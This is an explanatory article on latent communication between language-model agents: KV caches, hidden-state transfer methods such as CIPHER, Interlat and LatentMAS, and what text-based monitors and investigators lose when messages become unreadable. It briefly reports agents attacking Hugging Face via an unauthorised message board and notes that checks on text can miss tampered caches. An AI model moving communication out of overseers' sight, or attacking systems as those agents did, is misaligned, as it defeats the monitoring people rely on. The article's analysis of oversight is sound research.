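# Latent communication between AI models and its consequences for oversight

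## Tokens, hidden states and caches

Latent communication is the exchange of internal numerical states between AI models in place of written messages. These models are language models, neural networks that take in text and continue it piece by piece. Developers turn a language model into an agent by giving it instructions, tools such as file access or web search, and usually a memory, and letting it work through many steps. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent as a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". In Anthropic's system, a lead agent splits a question into parts, and other agents search in parallel and send back condensed findings.

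Agents of this kind normally send each other text. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys the alternatives, comparing eighteen representative works, all available by mid-July 2026, in which agents exchange internal states. People can read text but not internal states, so switching from one to the other would change what the agents' supervisors can check.

Suppose two agents work for a factory. The sender has opened a pump's maintenance log. The receiver has to fill in a warranty claim and needs one fact from the log, the day the pump failed. The log is slightly unclear. A worker on the Monday-to-Tuesday night shift noted the failure without a date, and a later entry mentions a repair call early on Tuesday. The sender will write an ordinary message, "The pump failed on Tuesday."

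### How the sender reads the log

A language model receives text as a sequence of numbers. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each one with its number in that vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a part number may be split into several. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download.

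Each token number then selects one row of a large table, the embedding matrix. That row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers (2,880 in gpt-oss-120b) that the model learned in training and uses wherever the token occurs. "Tuesday" starts from the same embedding in the log as in a poem. Embeddings contain no information about word order, so the model must supply it separately. Some models add it to the embeddings at the start, but gpt-oss-120b incorporates it at each layer.

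A layer is one stage of processing, and gpt-oss-120b has a stack of 36. Each layer takes in one list of numbers per token and outputs a new list for each. The list that a layer outputs for one token is called a hidden state. By the upper layers, the hidden state at "Tuesday" can reflect information from earlier words, such as that the date belongs to a repair call about the pump.

Attention is the operation that moves such information from one position to another. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Model Acceleration based on KV Cache Management*, set out the standard steps. From the numbers at each position the layer computes three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions.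 As a formula:

z = softmax(q Kᵀ / √d) V

Here q is the current query, K and V contain the keys and values so far, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A layer runs many of these comparisons in parallel. In gpt-oss-120b, every second layer uses only the last 128 tokens, and the others use the whole text so far. A feed-forward network, the other main part of a layer, then transforms the result at each position separately.

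Each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions, so its hidden state depends only on the text up to that point. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) bases its method for reconstructing a model's input on this property. The property also means that the keys and values of a finished position never change, so the software that runs the model can keep them in memory, in the KV cache. For every new token, the model computes only that token's queries, keys and values and takes the earlier keys and values from the cache. Without the cache, as Li and colleagues explain, the model would have to recompute the keys and values of the whole text at each step. The cache grows with the length of the text, by 36,864 numbers per token in gpt-oss-120b.

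Engineers introduced the cache to save time, but some papers use it as a message. *Agent Primitives* (2026), one of these papers, assumes that a model generates further text from the accumulated keys and values alone, without directly using the original tokens. This assumption is what makes it conceivable to send the cache as a message. Once the sender has read the log, its next words depend on the log only through the cache.

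### From a hidden state to a word

The model reads the log quickly, because it can process all the positions in parallel. Writing is slower and goes one token at a time. The last token's hidden state at the top layer passes through an output matrix, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the sender has already written "The pump failed on". With invented numbers, and leaving out the tokens that have next to no chance, the next step could look like this:

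| Candidate token | Score | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 | After sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 1.79 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Monday | 1.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 |

The exponentials of the three scores are about 6, 3 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. Before the softmax step, the software divides the scores by a setting called temperature. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains that at a temperature of 1, the draw follows the distribution the model learned. Lower temperatures make the highest-scoring token more likely, as the fourth column shows.

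In this run the draw produces "Tuesday". The software appends that token to the text, the model looks up the token's embedding and runs it through the layers, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a special end token. At a temperature of 1, three runs in ten would have sent the receiver "Monday", worded just as confidently.

Many current models write a good deal of intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before the message. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down one's working on a hard maths problem: one pass through the layers allows only so much computation, so the model writes an intermediate result and reads it back as input for the next step. For the pump, the chain of thought might record that the night shift covered two dates and that the repair call points to Tuesday. The model samples these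 tokens in the same way as any others, but labels them differently. The gpt-oss models mark each message with a channel, one for the chain of thought, one for tool calls and one for the answer that the user sees.

### The receiver starts again

Agents usually don't pass their chain of thought to other agents. In Anthropic's software for building agents, for example, a main agent can start subagents for separate pieces of work, and Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* specifies that only a subagent's final message returns to the agent that started it. A subagent may read dozens of files and return only a summary.

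*KVMARK* (2026), a paper on protecting caches in transit, describes the usual arrangement. The receiver splits the text into tokens again and starts from its own embedding layer, so none of the sender's internal representations are passed on. If another company trained the receiver, even the tokens may differ. If the sender and receiver are copies of one model, the sentence about the pump still produces different hidden states in each, because it follows a log in one and a half-finished warranty claim in the other.

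Sampling discards the probabilities. The receiver sees "Tuesday" and cannot tell whether it had a probability of 0.60 or 0.99. *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a single model does better when it keeps them. At each step, the model received a blend of the sampled token's embedding and the probability-weighted average of all token embeddings. Across four models and four benchmarks, in mathematics, arithmetic puzzles, science and programming, the blend matched or beat ordinary generation in all sixteen combinations, by 1.8 percentage points on average. The weighted average alone mostly lowered scores, and one model, QwQ-32B, fell from 76.3% to 53.4% in programming. Feeding back hidden states directly failed altogether, because the models could not use them without further training. The discarded probabilities therefore contain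 information that a model can use, though the gain in these tests was small, and a model trained only on token inputs may perform worse when it receives something else.

The probabilities also don't cleanly measure doubt about the facts, because they depend on wording too. In the pump example, the alternatives are different dates. If they had been "Tuesday" and "the", as in "the second day of the week", the same spread would have reflected a choice of wording, not doubt about the log.

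Text can also express uncertainty. The sender could have written that the pump probably failed on Tuesday, though the log is also consistent with Monday. Liu points out that one token can convey at most the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 17.6 bits for gpt-oss-120b, but grants that several tokens can convey more. On this account, information is lost because messages are short and senders leave things out.

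The larger omission here is the text log, though its information survives inside the sender in a fairly strict sense. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in models of the standard design, two different texts almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last position. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two texts that shared a state. The proof does not cover quantisation, the rounding of a model's numbers to a few bits, which OpenAI applied to most of the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Two states can also differ in ways that a second model cannot use.

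The text a model has read determines its hidden states, so anyone with the sender's model, the log and the first four words of the message could recompute the probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, apart from rounding errors. The receiver cannot, because it doesn't have the log. But the message it receives states the fact in words that any language model can read and that a person can check against the log.

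### Who can read the message on its way

The message passes between the two agents as ordinary text, so others, including people, can read it. While Anthropic was developing its research system, its engineers watched agents work step by step and noticed, among other things, that some kept searching when they already had enough results.

Software can scan a message before it is delivered. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, checks a subagent's final message for passages that look like instructions, such as imitations of the control tags that only the surrounding software should produce. The filter disables a false tag by inserting a backslash and adds a warning line at the top of the message. According to Anthropic, it never removes or rewords what the subagent wrote.

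Another language model can do the reading afterwards. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that OpenAI uses a monitor based on its GPT-5.4 Thinking model to review its own coding agents' completed sessions. The monitor examines the agents' tool use and reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to people.

Investigators may come even later. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, coordinating through an unauthorised message board. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how the agents had behaved.

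None of these readers gets a complete account from the text. Hashim notes that even the chain of thought only partly records what happens inside a model, and a monitor that saw only "The pump failed on Tuesday" would not learn that the date was in doubt. But all of these readers can read the sentence, and anyone who also has the log can check whether it is true.

The sender holds a cache of the whole log in memory, and a model can continue writing from that cache. Could the sender pass on the cache, or some of its hidden states, instead of the sentence, and could a receiver use them even if someone else had trained it? If agents did work that way, what would the engineer, the filter, the monitoring model and the investigator no longer be able to do?

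## What counts as latent communication

The sender in the factory could leave out the sentence about the pump and hand over its KV cache of the maintenance log instead. Any researcher in the field would call that latent communication, but definitions differ at the edges. Zhang and Emu (2027), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, define the term as protocols that transmit continuous internal representations without decoding them into natural language on the way. Liu uses a wider definition that also accepts modules of a single system as sender and receiver. For oversight a stricter version is more useful, because it separates situations in which people lose different things. It has three conditions:

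1. There are a distinct sender and a distinct receiver. Each has its own instructions and its own context (the text and other input it works from), and each could carry on, perhaps badly, if the link between them broke.
2. Continuous internal state crosses from one to the other. The receiver computes with numbers that the sender produced while processing its own input, and that the receiver could not have produced from what it already had.
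3. No step on the way turns that state into text.

"Continuous" here means that the receiver gets graded quantities, where 0.60 and 0.61 are nearly the same message, rather than symbols from a fixed list. The term is loose, since computers round every number. The internal state can be embeddings, hidden states or a KV cache. Some newer model designs also keep other kinds of state, and *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a way to transfer those too.

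The condition about text excludes messages that the sender has turned into text and then converted to numbers. Suppose two agents run on gpt-oss-120b, and the sender samples "Tuesday" and transmits that token's embedding. The receiver gets a list of 2,880 numbers, but there are only 201,088 possible lists, one per token, so anyone with the embedding matrix can look up the word. CIPHER, a 2023 method that Zhang and Emu discuss, sends an average of the vocabulary's embeddings, weighted by the probability the sender gives each token. That average generally matches no single token's embedding, so it counts as latent.

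### Reasoning inside one model

Latent reasoning is the closest relative. Here a single model carries its own internal state forward from step to step. The best-known example is Coconut, short for "Chain of Continuous Thought", which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, built on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Instead of sampling a token and looking up its embedding, Coconut uses the last hidden state itself as the next input. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) writes this as

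h_k = f(h_{k−1})

where h_k is the hidden state after k latent steps and f is the model. The same model, with the same question in its context, stands at both ends of each step, so there is no distinct sender or receiver.

Models don't acquire this ability by themselves. Hao and colleagues began with written reasoning and replaced it with hidden states one step at a time over several stages of training. When they skipped the stages, accuracy on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, came to 14.4%, slightly worse than with no reasoning at all. They also used ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that they designed to require search:

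| How GPT-2 learned the task | GSM8k | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only, no reasoning | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's stages, with a fixed "pause" token in place of hidden states | 24.1% | 96.6% |

On ProsQA, the model did almost as well with pause tokens (bottom row) as with latent reasoning, even though a pause token has the same embedding every time and carries no intermediate result forward. The staged training therefore seems to explain most of the gain on these puzzles. On the maths problems, hidden states beat pause tokens by ten percentage points, but written reasoning did better still, using about three times as many generated tokens. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) has since reproduced Coconut on the newer models Llama3-1B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

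Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before choosing a token, also keep their state inside one model. The essay *What is neuralese?* relays leaks suggesting that OpenAI's model Astra reuses some of its layers in this way.

Latent reasoning can leave an overseer with no written chain of thought to read, even when every message between agents is in plain English. Latent communication can make the messages unreadable while each agent still writes out its reasoning. Liu points out that the engineering also differs, since state that travels between agents needs version numbers, access control and compatibility checks, while state that stays inside one model needs no network format.

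### Text, stored caches, weights and training data

A message sent as text doesn't count as latent, even if people find it hard to read. Agents might drift into a private shorthand, or a model might hide information in innocent-looking words, but in both cases tokens still pass between the agents. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy on the forum LessWrong, calls hiding information in a written chain of thought "encoded reasoning" and lists it separately from reasoning in vectors. An investigator who doesn't understand a text message can still store it, search it and feed exactly the same words to another model.

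A fixed set of symbols doesn't make a message understandable to people. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes an experiment in which a sender had to tell a receiver, with one symbol, which of two photographs was the target. The agents did nearly as well when the experimenters replaced the photographs with random noise, so the symbols apparently encoded shallow visual differences between the two pictures rather than concepts like "dog" or "car".

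Reusing a stored cache is harder to classify. Suppose two copies of one model have both received the maintenance log as text, and the second loads the cache that the first computed from it. The second copy saves some computation but gains no information, because it could have computed the same cache itself, so this isn't latent communication. Liu treats this kind of cache reuse as a separate subject because its purpose is to avoid computation.

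A system built for another purpose can still count as latent communication. DroidSpeak, which Zhang and Emu describe as a system for cutting waiting times, reuses a prompt's cache across models that have the same architecture. Such models can have different weights, the numbers that a model learned in training and applies to every input. They would then compute different caches from the same prompt, and the receiver would take in numbers that it could not have produced, which strictly meets the definition. An overseer who has the prompt and the sender's model can at least recompute the cache and check that nothing was added to it.

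Weights don't count as latent communication because they are not messages about a particular input. Two agents with identical weights have the same tendencies, but neither has access to what the other has just read. Gradients, the corrections a training program calculates from a model's errors, don't count either, because they change the receiver's weights rather than entering its computation as input.

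Developers also often train one model on another's outputs. The outputs are usually text, and the two models need no link after training. The same is true of subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. Liu mentions a more radical example, *Latent Agents* (2026), whose method trains a whole debate between agents into a single model, which then runs with no other agent to communicate with.

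### Hard cases

Two agents that are copies of one model count as sender and receiver because they have different instructions and contexts. For example, one may have read a pump's log while the other is filling in a warranty claim. If both had the same material, the sender might have nothing to add. Zhang and Emu devised a test for this. They have the receiver generate a message for itself, through the same interface and with the same amount of computation, and compare its performance using that message with its performance using the sender's. If the two are equal, the separate agent added nothing. Counting copies as sender and receiver matters for oversight because they can have different permissions. If only the sender may open customer files, a latent message could carry their contents to an agent that isn't allowed to see them.

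A vision encoder is a network that turns an image into vectors, which a language model takes in alongside its token embeddings. These vectors pass between two networks without being turned into text, but the encoder has no instructions or task of its own, so there is no distinct sender. Whether this is called latent communication usually matters little to an overseer, who can still inspect the image. The exception is a system like Vision Wormhole, which Liu includes in his survey. It encodes another agent's hidden states and feeds them in through the receiver's visual input, so there is a second agent involved and no image to inspect.

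Lazaridou and Baroni argue that a continuous vector passed between two networks is equivalent to one more layer in a larger network that contains both. It gives each agent access to the other's internal states, and so turns the agents into "a single large network". On their account, only a channel of discrete symbols makes a system truly multi-agent. If they are right, latent communication is impossible, because agents that share their internal states are no longer separate.

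The argument fits agents that learn together, with error signals passing through the channel, which are the systems it addresses. It is weaker for two language-model agents that were trained beforehand and then given separate instructions, tools and permissions. An operator can stop one of them and leave the other running, regardless of what they have communicated.

A model that resumes later from its own saved cache is one agent with one context, so it does not meet the requirement of a distinct sender and receiver. Liu nevertheless includes such a system, Shkolnikov's *Agent Memory* (2026), among his eighteen works. It stores each agent's cache on disk, rounded to four bits per number, and reloads it when needed, which avoids about 15.7 seconds of reprocessing per agent for a context of about 4,000 tokens. For an overseer, who controls the file matters more than whether the system counts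 as latent communication. As long as the session's text survives and nobody alters the cache, the text accounts for what the model knows. If someone loads the file into an agent with different instructions, it becomes a latent message.

The last case is a message that contains both text and vectors. It counts as latent because the vectors still reach the receiver without becoming text. This case matters a great deal for oversight because the text can look like the complete record. For example, the sender might write "The pump failed on Tuesday" and attach a cache of the entire log. Liu cites work by Brito and Baquero (2026) in which checks that examined only the text could miss tampering with an attached cache.

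### DIAL, CommNet and "neuralese"

Researchers connected neural networks in this way well before language-model agents existed. Accounts of this work usually start with two papers from May 2016. Their agents were small networks that learned from scratch by playing cooperative games and could not read or write a human language.

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) introduced DIAL, or "differentiable inter-agent learning". Each agent sees only part of the situation. At every step, its network outputs values for the possible actions and a message, which is a real number. During training, the software adds random noise to the message, squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1 and passes it to the next agent. Because these steps are differentiable, gradients can flow from the receiver back to the sender, and the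 sender learns in which direction to change its message. Without these gradients, an agent has to find useful messages by trial and error and is rewarded only if the other agent happens to interpret them correctly.

After training, DIAL's agents send 1 if m is above zero and 0 otherwise. The messages in the published experiments were therefore continuous only during training, and the trained agents would not meet the definition, although Foerster and colleagues note that the method can also handle continuous messages. Their paper also shows that sharing weights, passing gradients and sending messages are separate. They ran DIAL with and without shared weights, and gradients passed back from receiver to sender only during training, while agents sent messages both during training and afterwards.

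CommNet, by Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, kept its messages continuous in use. Every agent holds a hidden vector h, and with J agents, agent j receives the average of the others' vectors:

c_j = (1 / (J − 1)) · Σ h_k, summed over all agents k other than j

The next stage of the network combines c_j with the agent's own vector. In one test, the agents drove cars through a simulated junction, and each car could see only the squares directly around it. A run failed if any cars collided within 40 steps. With the best of the three network types, CommNet failed in 1.6% of runs. Agents without communication failed in 9.4% of runs, and agents that exchanged discrete symbols failed in 8.4%. Many of the vectors that the cars sent were close to zero, which suggests that the agents mostly communicated only when they had something to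 report.

Four years before Lazaridou and Baroni argued for the single-network view, Sukhbaatar and colleagues had already accepted it. They wrote that because all the agents share one reward, there is "no difference" between giving each agent its own controller and treating the agents as pieces of a larger model.

Andreas, Dragan and Klein introduced the word "neuralese" a year later in *Translating Neuralese* (2017). They describe a game in which two cars exchange vectors as they cross an intersection without seeing each other. Nobody could tell from the vectors whether the cars were reporting their exact coordinates at every step or just announcing when they entered and left. Citing both 2016 papers, they called such vectors "an artificial language we might call 'neuralese'" and proposed a method for translating them. Their slides show a message as a few decimal numbers, with the translation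 "all clear".

The word "neuralese" has since gained a second meaning. UniReps' *Neural Babel* still uses it for a vector that a speaker network sends to a listener network. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* and *What is neuralese?* apply it to a model that feeds its own vectors back to itself, as Coconut does. A warning about neuralese may therefore concern latent reasoning, latent communication or both.

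### What pretrained language models changed

The agents of 2016 learned their messages and their behaviour together, so a CommNet vector was meaningful only to agents that had trained with the sender, and only in the game they had played. A language model has already learned its representations from enormous amounts of text before anyone connects it to another model. Liu therefore describes the task as exposing these existing representations and aligning them with the receiver's without damaging what the models can already do, rather than getting models to develop a new code.

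Some methods need no training for this. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the hidden states from the sender's last layer by a directly calculated matrix, adjusts the size of the resulting vectors, and places them in front of the receiver's input. Peng, Zhang and colleagues evaluated the method on four models from two families, in mathematics, programming and question answering.

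Developers can extract hidden states only from models whose internals they can inspect, and Liu credits the release of model families such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral with making this routine. He also points to better software for handling caches and toolkits for easily running several agents together. In his view, these developments came together around 2023 and 2024.

Overseers also start from a different position with language-model agents, which already exchange written messages that a latent channel may replace. The cars at the junction had no written messages, so any translation of their vectors was a gain.

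## How latent messages are made and delivered

After the sender in the factory reads the maintenance log, it holds several kinds of internal state, and whoever builds the channel has to choose which to send. Liu sorts the choices by what the sender transfers, which of the sender's layers and internal spaces match which of the receiver's, and how the receiver takes the state into its own computation. Text requires none of these decisions because every language model reads it through its embedding layer. Of the eighteen works in Liu's survey, nine use KV caches, four use hidden states and one uses embeddings. The other four use something else or only review other work.

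### Averaged embeddings

The method that sends embeddings is CIPHER. *Let Models Speak Ciphers* (2023) presents it as a way for models to debate, which means that they answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. At each step, instead of a randomly drawn token, the sender passes on the probability-weighted average of the vocabulary's embeddings:

e = Σ p(v) · E(v), summed over all tokens v

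Here p(v) is the probability of token v and E(v) is its embedding. With the invented probabilities for the pump, the vector would be 0.60 · E(Tuesday) + 0.30 · E(Monday) + 0.10 · E(Wednesday). The receiver takes in a series of these vectors at its input in place of token embeddings, so some trace of "Monday" reaches it.

The two models must share a vocabulary but can have different embeddings. LLaMA-65B and LLaMA2-70B, two early models from Meta, share a tokenizer but have different embedding matrices. For this pair, the software stores both models' embeddings of every token and computes the average from the receiver's, so the sender in effect transmits only its probabilities.

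The CIPHER experiments used three-round debates between two models on five reasoning datasets. Some paired a model with a copy of itself running at a different temperature. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, debating in text improved on a single answer, and CIPHER added a further 0.5% to 3.5%, depending on the model. *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (Ramesh and Li, 2025) points out that CIPHER saves no computation, because the sender has to produce as many averaged embeddings as it would tokens.

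### A single hidden state

CIPHER works at the model's output, where the hidden state has already become a set of word probabilities. Ramesh and Li intervene earlier. They cite studies in which researchers tried to read facts about the input out of each layer. This worked best from about the middle of the model and less well near the end, where the state narrows to a prediction of the next word. Their method therefore takes one hidden state from inside the sender:

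1. The sender, A, processes its prompt up to layer k and stops. Its hidden state at the last token is a.
2. The receiver, B, processes its own prompt up to layer j. Its hidden state at the last token is b.
3. The software replaces b with f(a, b), and B continues from layer j + 1 and writes its answer.

For f, Ramesh and Li tried the sum a + b, the mean (a + b)/2, and replacing b with a, so that f(a, b) = a. Replacement worked best. They suspect that a sum is unlike anything B normally processes, since its magnitude is about twice that of a typical hidden state. They also think losing b does B little harm, because most of the information B needs is still available at the earlier positions.

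They tested the method on two games, with two copies of the same Llama model as agents A and B. In Countries, A reads a sentence such as "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens" and B has to name the country Alice is in. In Tip Sheets, A reads news about three companies and B has to pick one to invest in. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights.

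| What B receives from A | Countries, 3B | Countries, 8B | Tip Sheets, 3B | Tip Sheets, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 2.0 | 38.6 | 54.3 |
| A written message | 69.0 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 85.7 |
| One hidden state, replacing B's own | 78.0 | 83.0 | 90.0 | 95.7 |
| (One model sees both prompts) | 84.0 | 86.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

A single vector did better than a written message in all four cases. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because Ramesh and Li chose layer 26 for both agents after trying many pairs of layers on these same two games.

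In a second set of tests, the 3B model was the sender and the 8B model the receiver, and both saw the same question. The sender could therefore contribute only what it knew or worked out differently. The text baseline was a two-round debate, and the tests used 100 questions from each of the seven datasets. Sending the hidden state beat the debate on five datasets and tied on one, professional law. On GSM8K the debate won, 75% to 64%, possibly because writing lets models work through a calculation.

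The paper's headline gain of 27% is a relative gain on formal logic, where accuracy rose from 37% to 47%. The 8B model alone scored 42%. Some baselines look odd. The 3B model got none of the multiple-choice law questions right, although guessing among four options would give about 25%. Ramesh and Li counted only exact matches, so the format of the answers probably affected the scores.

Sending a latent message also takes less computation. To write a message of M tokens, the sender has to run M times, but to send the activation a, it runs once, and only up to layer k. Ramesh and Li put the total computation at less than a quarter of what text debate needs. For models whose internal spaces differ, they also propose a linear map that converts a before insertion. The map, trained on 3,072 ordinary sentences, raised the law score from 30% to 45% but lowered the psychology score from 85% to 70%.

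### A sequence of hidden states

One vector may suffice for the name of a country, but a plan with many steps is likely to need more. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, built Interlat, which sends one hidden state for every token of a plan. The sender writes a plan of L tokens, and just before each token the software records the hidden state of the last layer. The message is the whole sequence, H = [h₁, h₂, …, h_L]. The receiver's input then becomes

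E = [e(x₁), …, e(x_i), g(H), e(x_j)]

where e(x₁) and the vectors after it are the token embeddings of the task, x_i and x_j are special tokens that mark the beginning and end of the message, and g is an adapter, consisting of a small attention layer and a projection. In Liu's terms, the last layer of the sender feeds the first layer of the receiver.

This connection needs training, since a last-layer state is shaped for predicting a word and the first layer expects embeddings. Du and colleagues trained the adapter and the receiver together, with a loss (the quantity that training reduces) made of three parts:

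L_total = L_task + λ_S · L_sep + λ_A · L_align

L_task measures errors on the task. L_sep falls as the receiver's predictions with the right message diverge from its predictions with a message from another task, which penalizes the receiver for ignoring the message. L_align keeps the predictions close to those the receiver would make if it got the same plan as text, because otherwise it could lower L_sep by writing nonsense. The two λ values set how much each part counts. The software also replaced a random share of the hidden states early in a message with the embeddings of the plan's tokens, which gave the receiver familiar input to start from. The receiver did not distinguish right messages from wrong ones for roughly the first 2,000 training steps, then learned to do so quite suddenly.

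The main test was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating something and putting it away, with a limit of 20 steps. With Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, as receiver, the success rates were:

| What the receiver gets | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Latent message | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| Written plan, receiver fine-tuned on written plans | 67.1% | 64.9% |
| Written plan in place of the latent message | 64.3% | 62.4% |
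| No message | 62.1% | 62.2% |
| Latent message from a different task | 61.4% | 61.9% |

Interlat's advantage over the better of the two text baselines is 3.4 points on seen tasks and half a point on unseen ones. Success on seen tasks depended heavily on the training, dropping to 4.1% without the adapter and to 33.1% without the gradual introduction of hidden states. With a much smaller receiver, which had half a billion weights, success on unseen tasks was about the same when random noise replaced the message (57.2%) as with the real message (57.5%). On MATH, a set of competition problems, Interlat scored 36.9% overall and the fine-tuned text baseline 38.4%, though Interlat was slightly ahead on the hardest problems.

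The full-length message saves no time, because the sender still generates the whole plan token by token, which took 9.19 seconds. Du and colleagues therefore trained a separate sender that feeds its hidden states back into itself and produces a short message directly. This sender produced an eight-vector message in 0.20 seconds. With that message, the receiver completed 66.4% of seen tasks but only 60.5% of unseen ones, slightly fewer unseen tasks than it completed with no message.

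The paper also reports a 24-fold speed-up, based on comparing the 9.19 seconds for the full latent message with 0.39 seconds for eight vectors from a sender without the special training. Liu lists this as a speed-up over text, but Du and colleagues compared two latent messages. However, a written plan of the same length as the full latent message would presumably take about as long to generate.

### The KV cache

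A receiver that gets a cache can look back at everything the sender has read, including the parts that the sender didn't think worth mentioning. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, combine this with latent reasoning in a system called LatentMAS. All its agents run on the same model, and it works without any training:

1. The first agent reads its instructions and the question. The last layer produces a hidden state h at the final position.
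2. The software multiplies h by a matrix W_a and feeds the result, e = h · W_a, back in as the next input instead of a token embedding. It repeats this m times, and the m new hidden states are the agent's "latent thoughts".
3. The software copies the keys and values of every layer, for the input and for the latent thoughts.
4. At each layer, the software places the copied keys and values in front of the second agent's own: K = [K_sender; K_receiver] and V = [V_sender; V_receiver]. The second agent then produces latent thoughts in turn.
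5. The process continues along the chain, and only the last agent writes text.

The matrix W_a corrects the mismatch that Interlat's adapter has to learn to correct. LatentMAS calculates it from the model's input embedding matrix, W_in, and its output matrix, W_out, as W_a ≈ W_out† · W_in, where † denotes the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none. W_a is the linear map that comes closest, across the vocabulary, to turning each token's output vector into its input embedding. Using W_a raised accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3 points in tests on three tasks.

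Zou and colleagues evaluated LatentMAS on nine benchmarks with Qwen3 models of three sizes and two Llama 3 models. In the sequential arrangement, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work one after another. In the hierarchical arrangement, specialists in mathematics, science and programming work separately, and a summariser combines their results. In the text baseline, the same agents pass on their reasoning as written text. The table gives accuracy, output tokens and seconds per run for some of the sequential results with Qwen3-8B.

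| Benchmark | One agent | Four agents, text | Four agents, LatentMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 81.1%; 1,280; 449 s | 92.3%; 2,324; 1,739 s | 93.8%; 860; 543 s |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 53.0%; 2,098; 476 s | 75.0%; 4,260; 1,923 s | 75.3%; 1,555; 928 s |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 64.8%; 2,053; 1,064 s | 69.5%; 3,695; 3,628 s | 74.6%; 1,164; 1,275 s |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 46.7%; 14,692; 450 s | 53.3%; 45,088; 3,150 s | 53.3%; 8,699; 820 s |

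The paper's best-known figure, an accuracy gain of 14.6%, is the average improvement over a single agent. Most of that improvement comes from using four agents instead of one, as the MedQA row shows. Zou and colleagues report average gains over text communication of 2.8% in the sequential arrangement and 4.6% in the hierarchical one. These seem to be relative gains too, since the average gain across the 24 sequential comparisons with Qwen3 models is about 1.5 percentage points. On AIME, which has 30 problems a year, the largest sequential gain over text is one more problem solved.

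LatentMAS reduced token use and running time much more than it improved accuracy. It used 70.8% fewer output tokens than text in the sequential arrangement and 83.7% fewer in the hierarchical one, and ran about four times as fast in both. One would expect a reduction in tokens of about three quarters when three of four agents stop writing. LatentMAS still took longer than a single agent in all four rows of the table.

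Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the later agents rely on the latent thoughts, the copied input or neither. Independent tests of LatentMAS have since examined this question.

### What "lossless" means

Zou and colleagues describe the transfer as lossless. They support this with a theorem that an agent given the preceding agents' cache produces the same outputs as it would if given those agents' outputs directly as input. For agents that think in vectors, the "outputs" are the latent thoughts, so the theorem compares two ways of delivering the same vectors. It doesn't compare the vectors with a written message or establish whether they contain anything useful.

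The two ways are exactly equivalent only if the receiver would have computed the same keys and values itself. Keys and values depend on the model's weights, each token's position and everything before it. So the receiver must be a copy of the sender and number positions the same way, and it must process the sender's material before its own instructions. A cache from a different model would need translation.

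*Agent Primitives* spells out a weaker version of this assumption:

p(y | Z_A, x_B) ≈ p(y | s_A, x_B)

Here s_A is everything the sender has read and written, Z_A is the resulting cache, x_B is the receiver's instructions and y is what the receiver writes. In this system the sender's cache comes after the receiver's instructions. The sender computed the cache without those instructions, so the two sides of the equation can only be approximately equal. Many current models mark a token's position by rotating its key through an angle that grows with the position, so the software also corrects the positions by rotating each of the sender's keys further, by the angle that corresponds to the length of the receiver's instructions.

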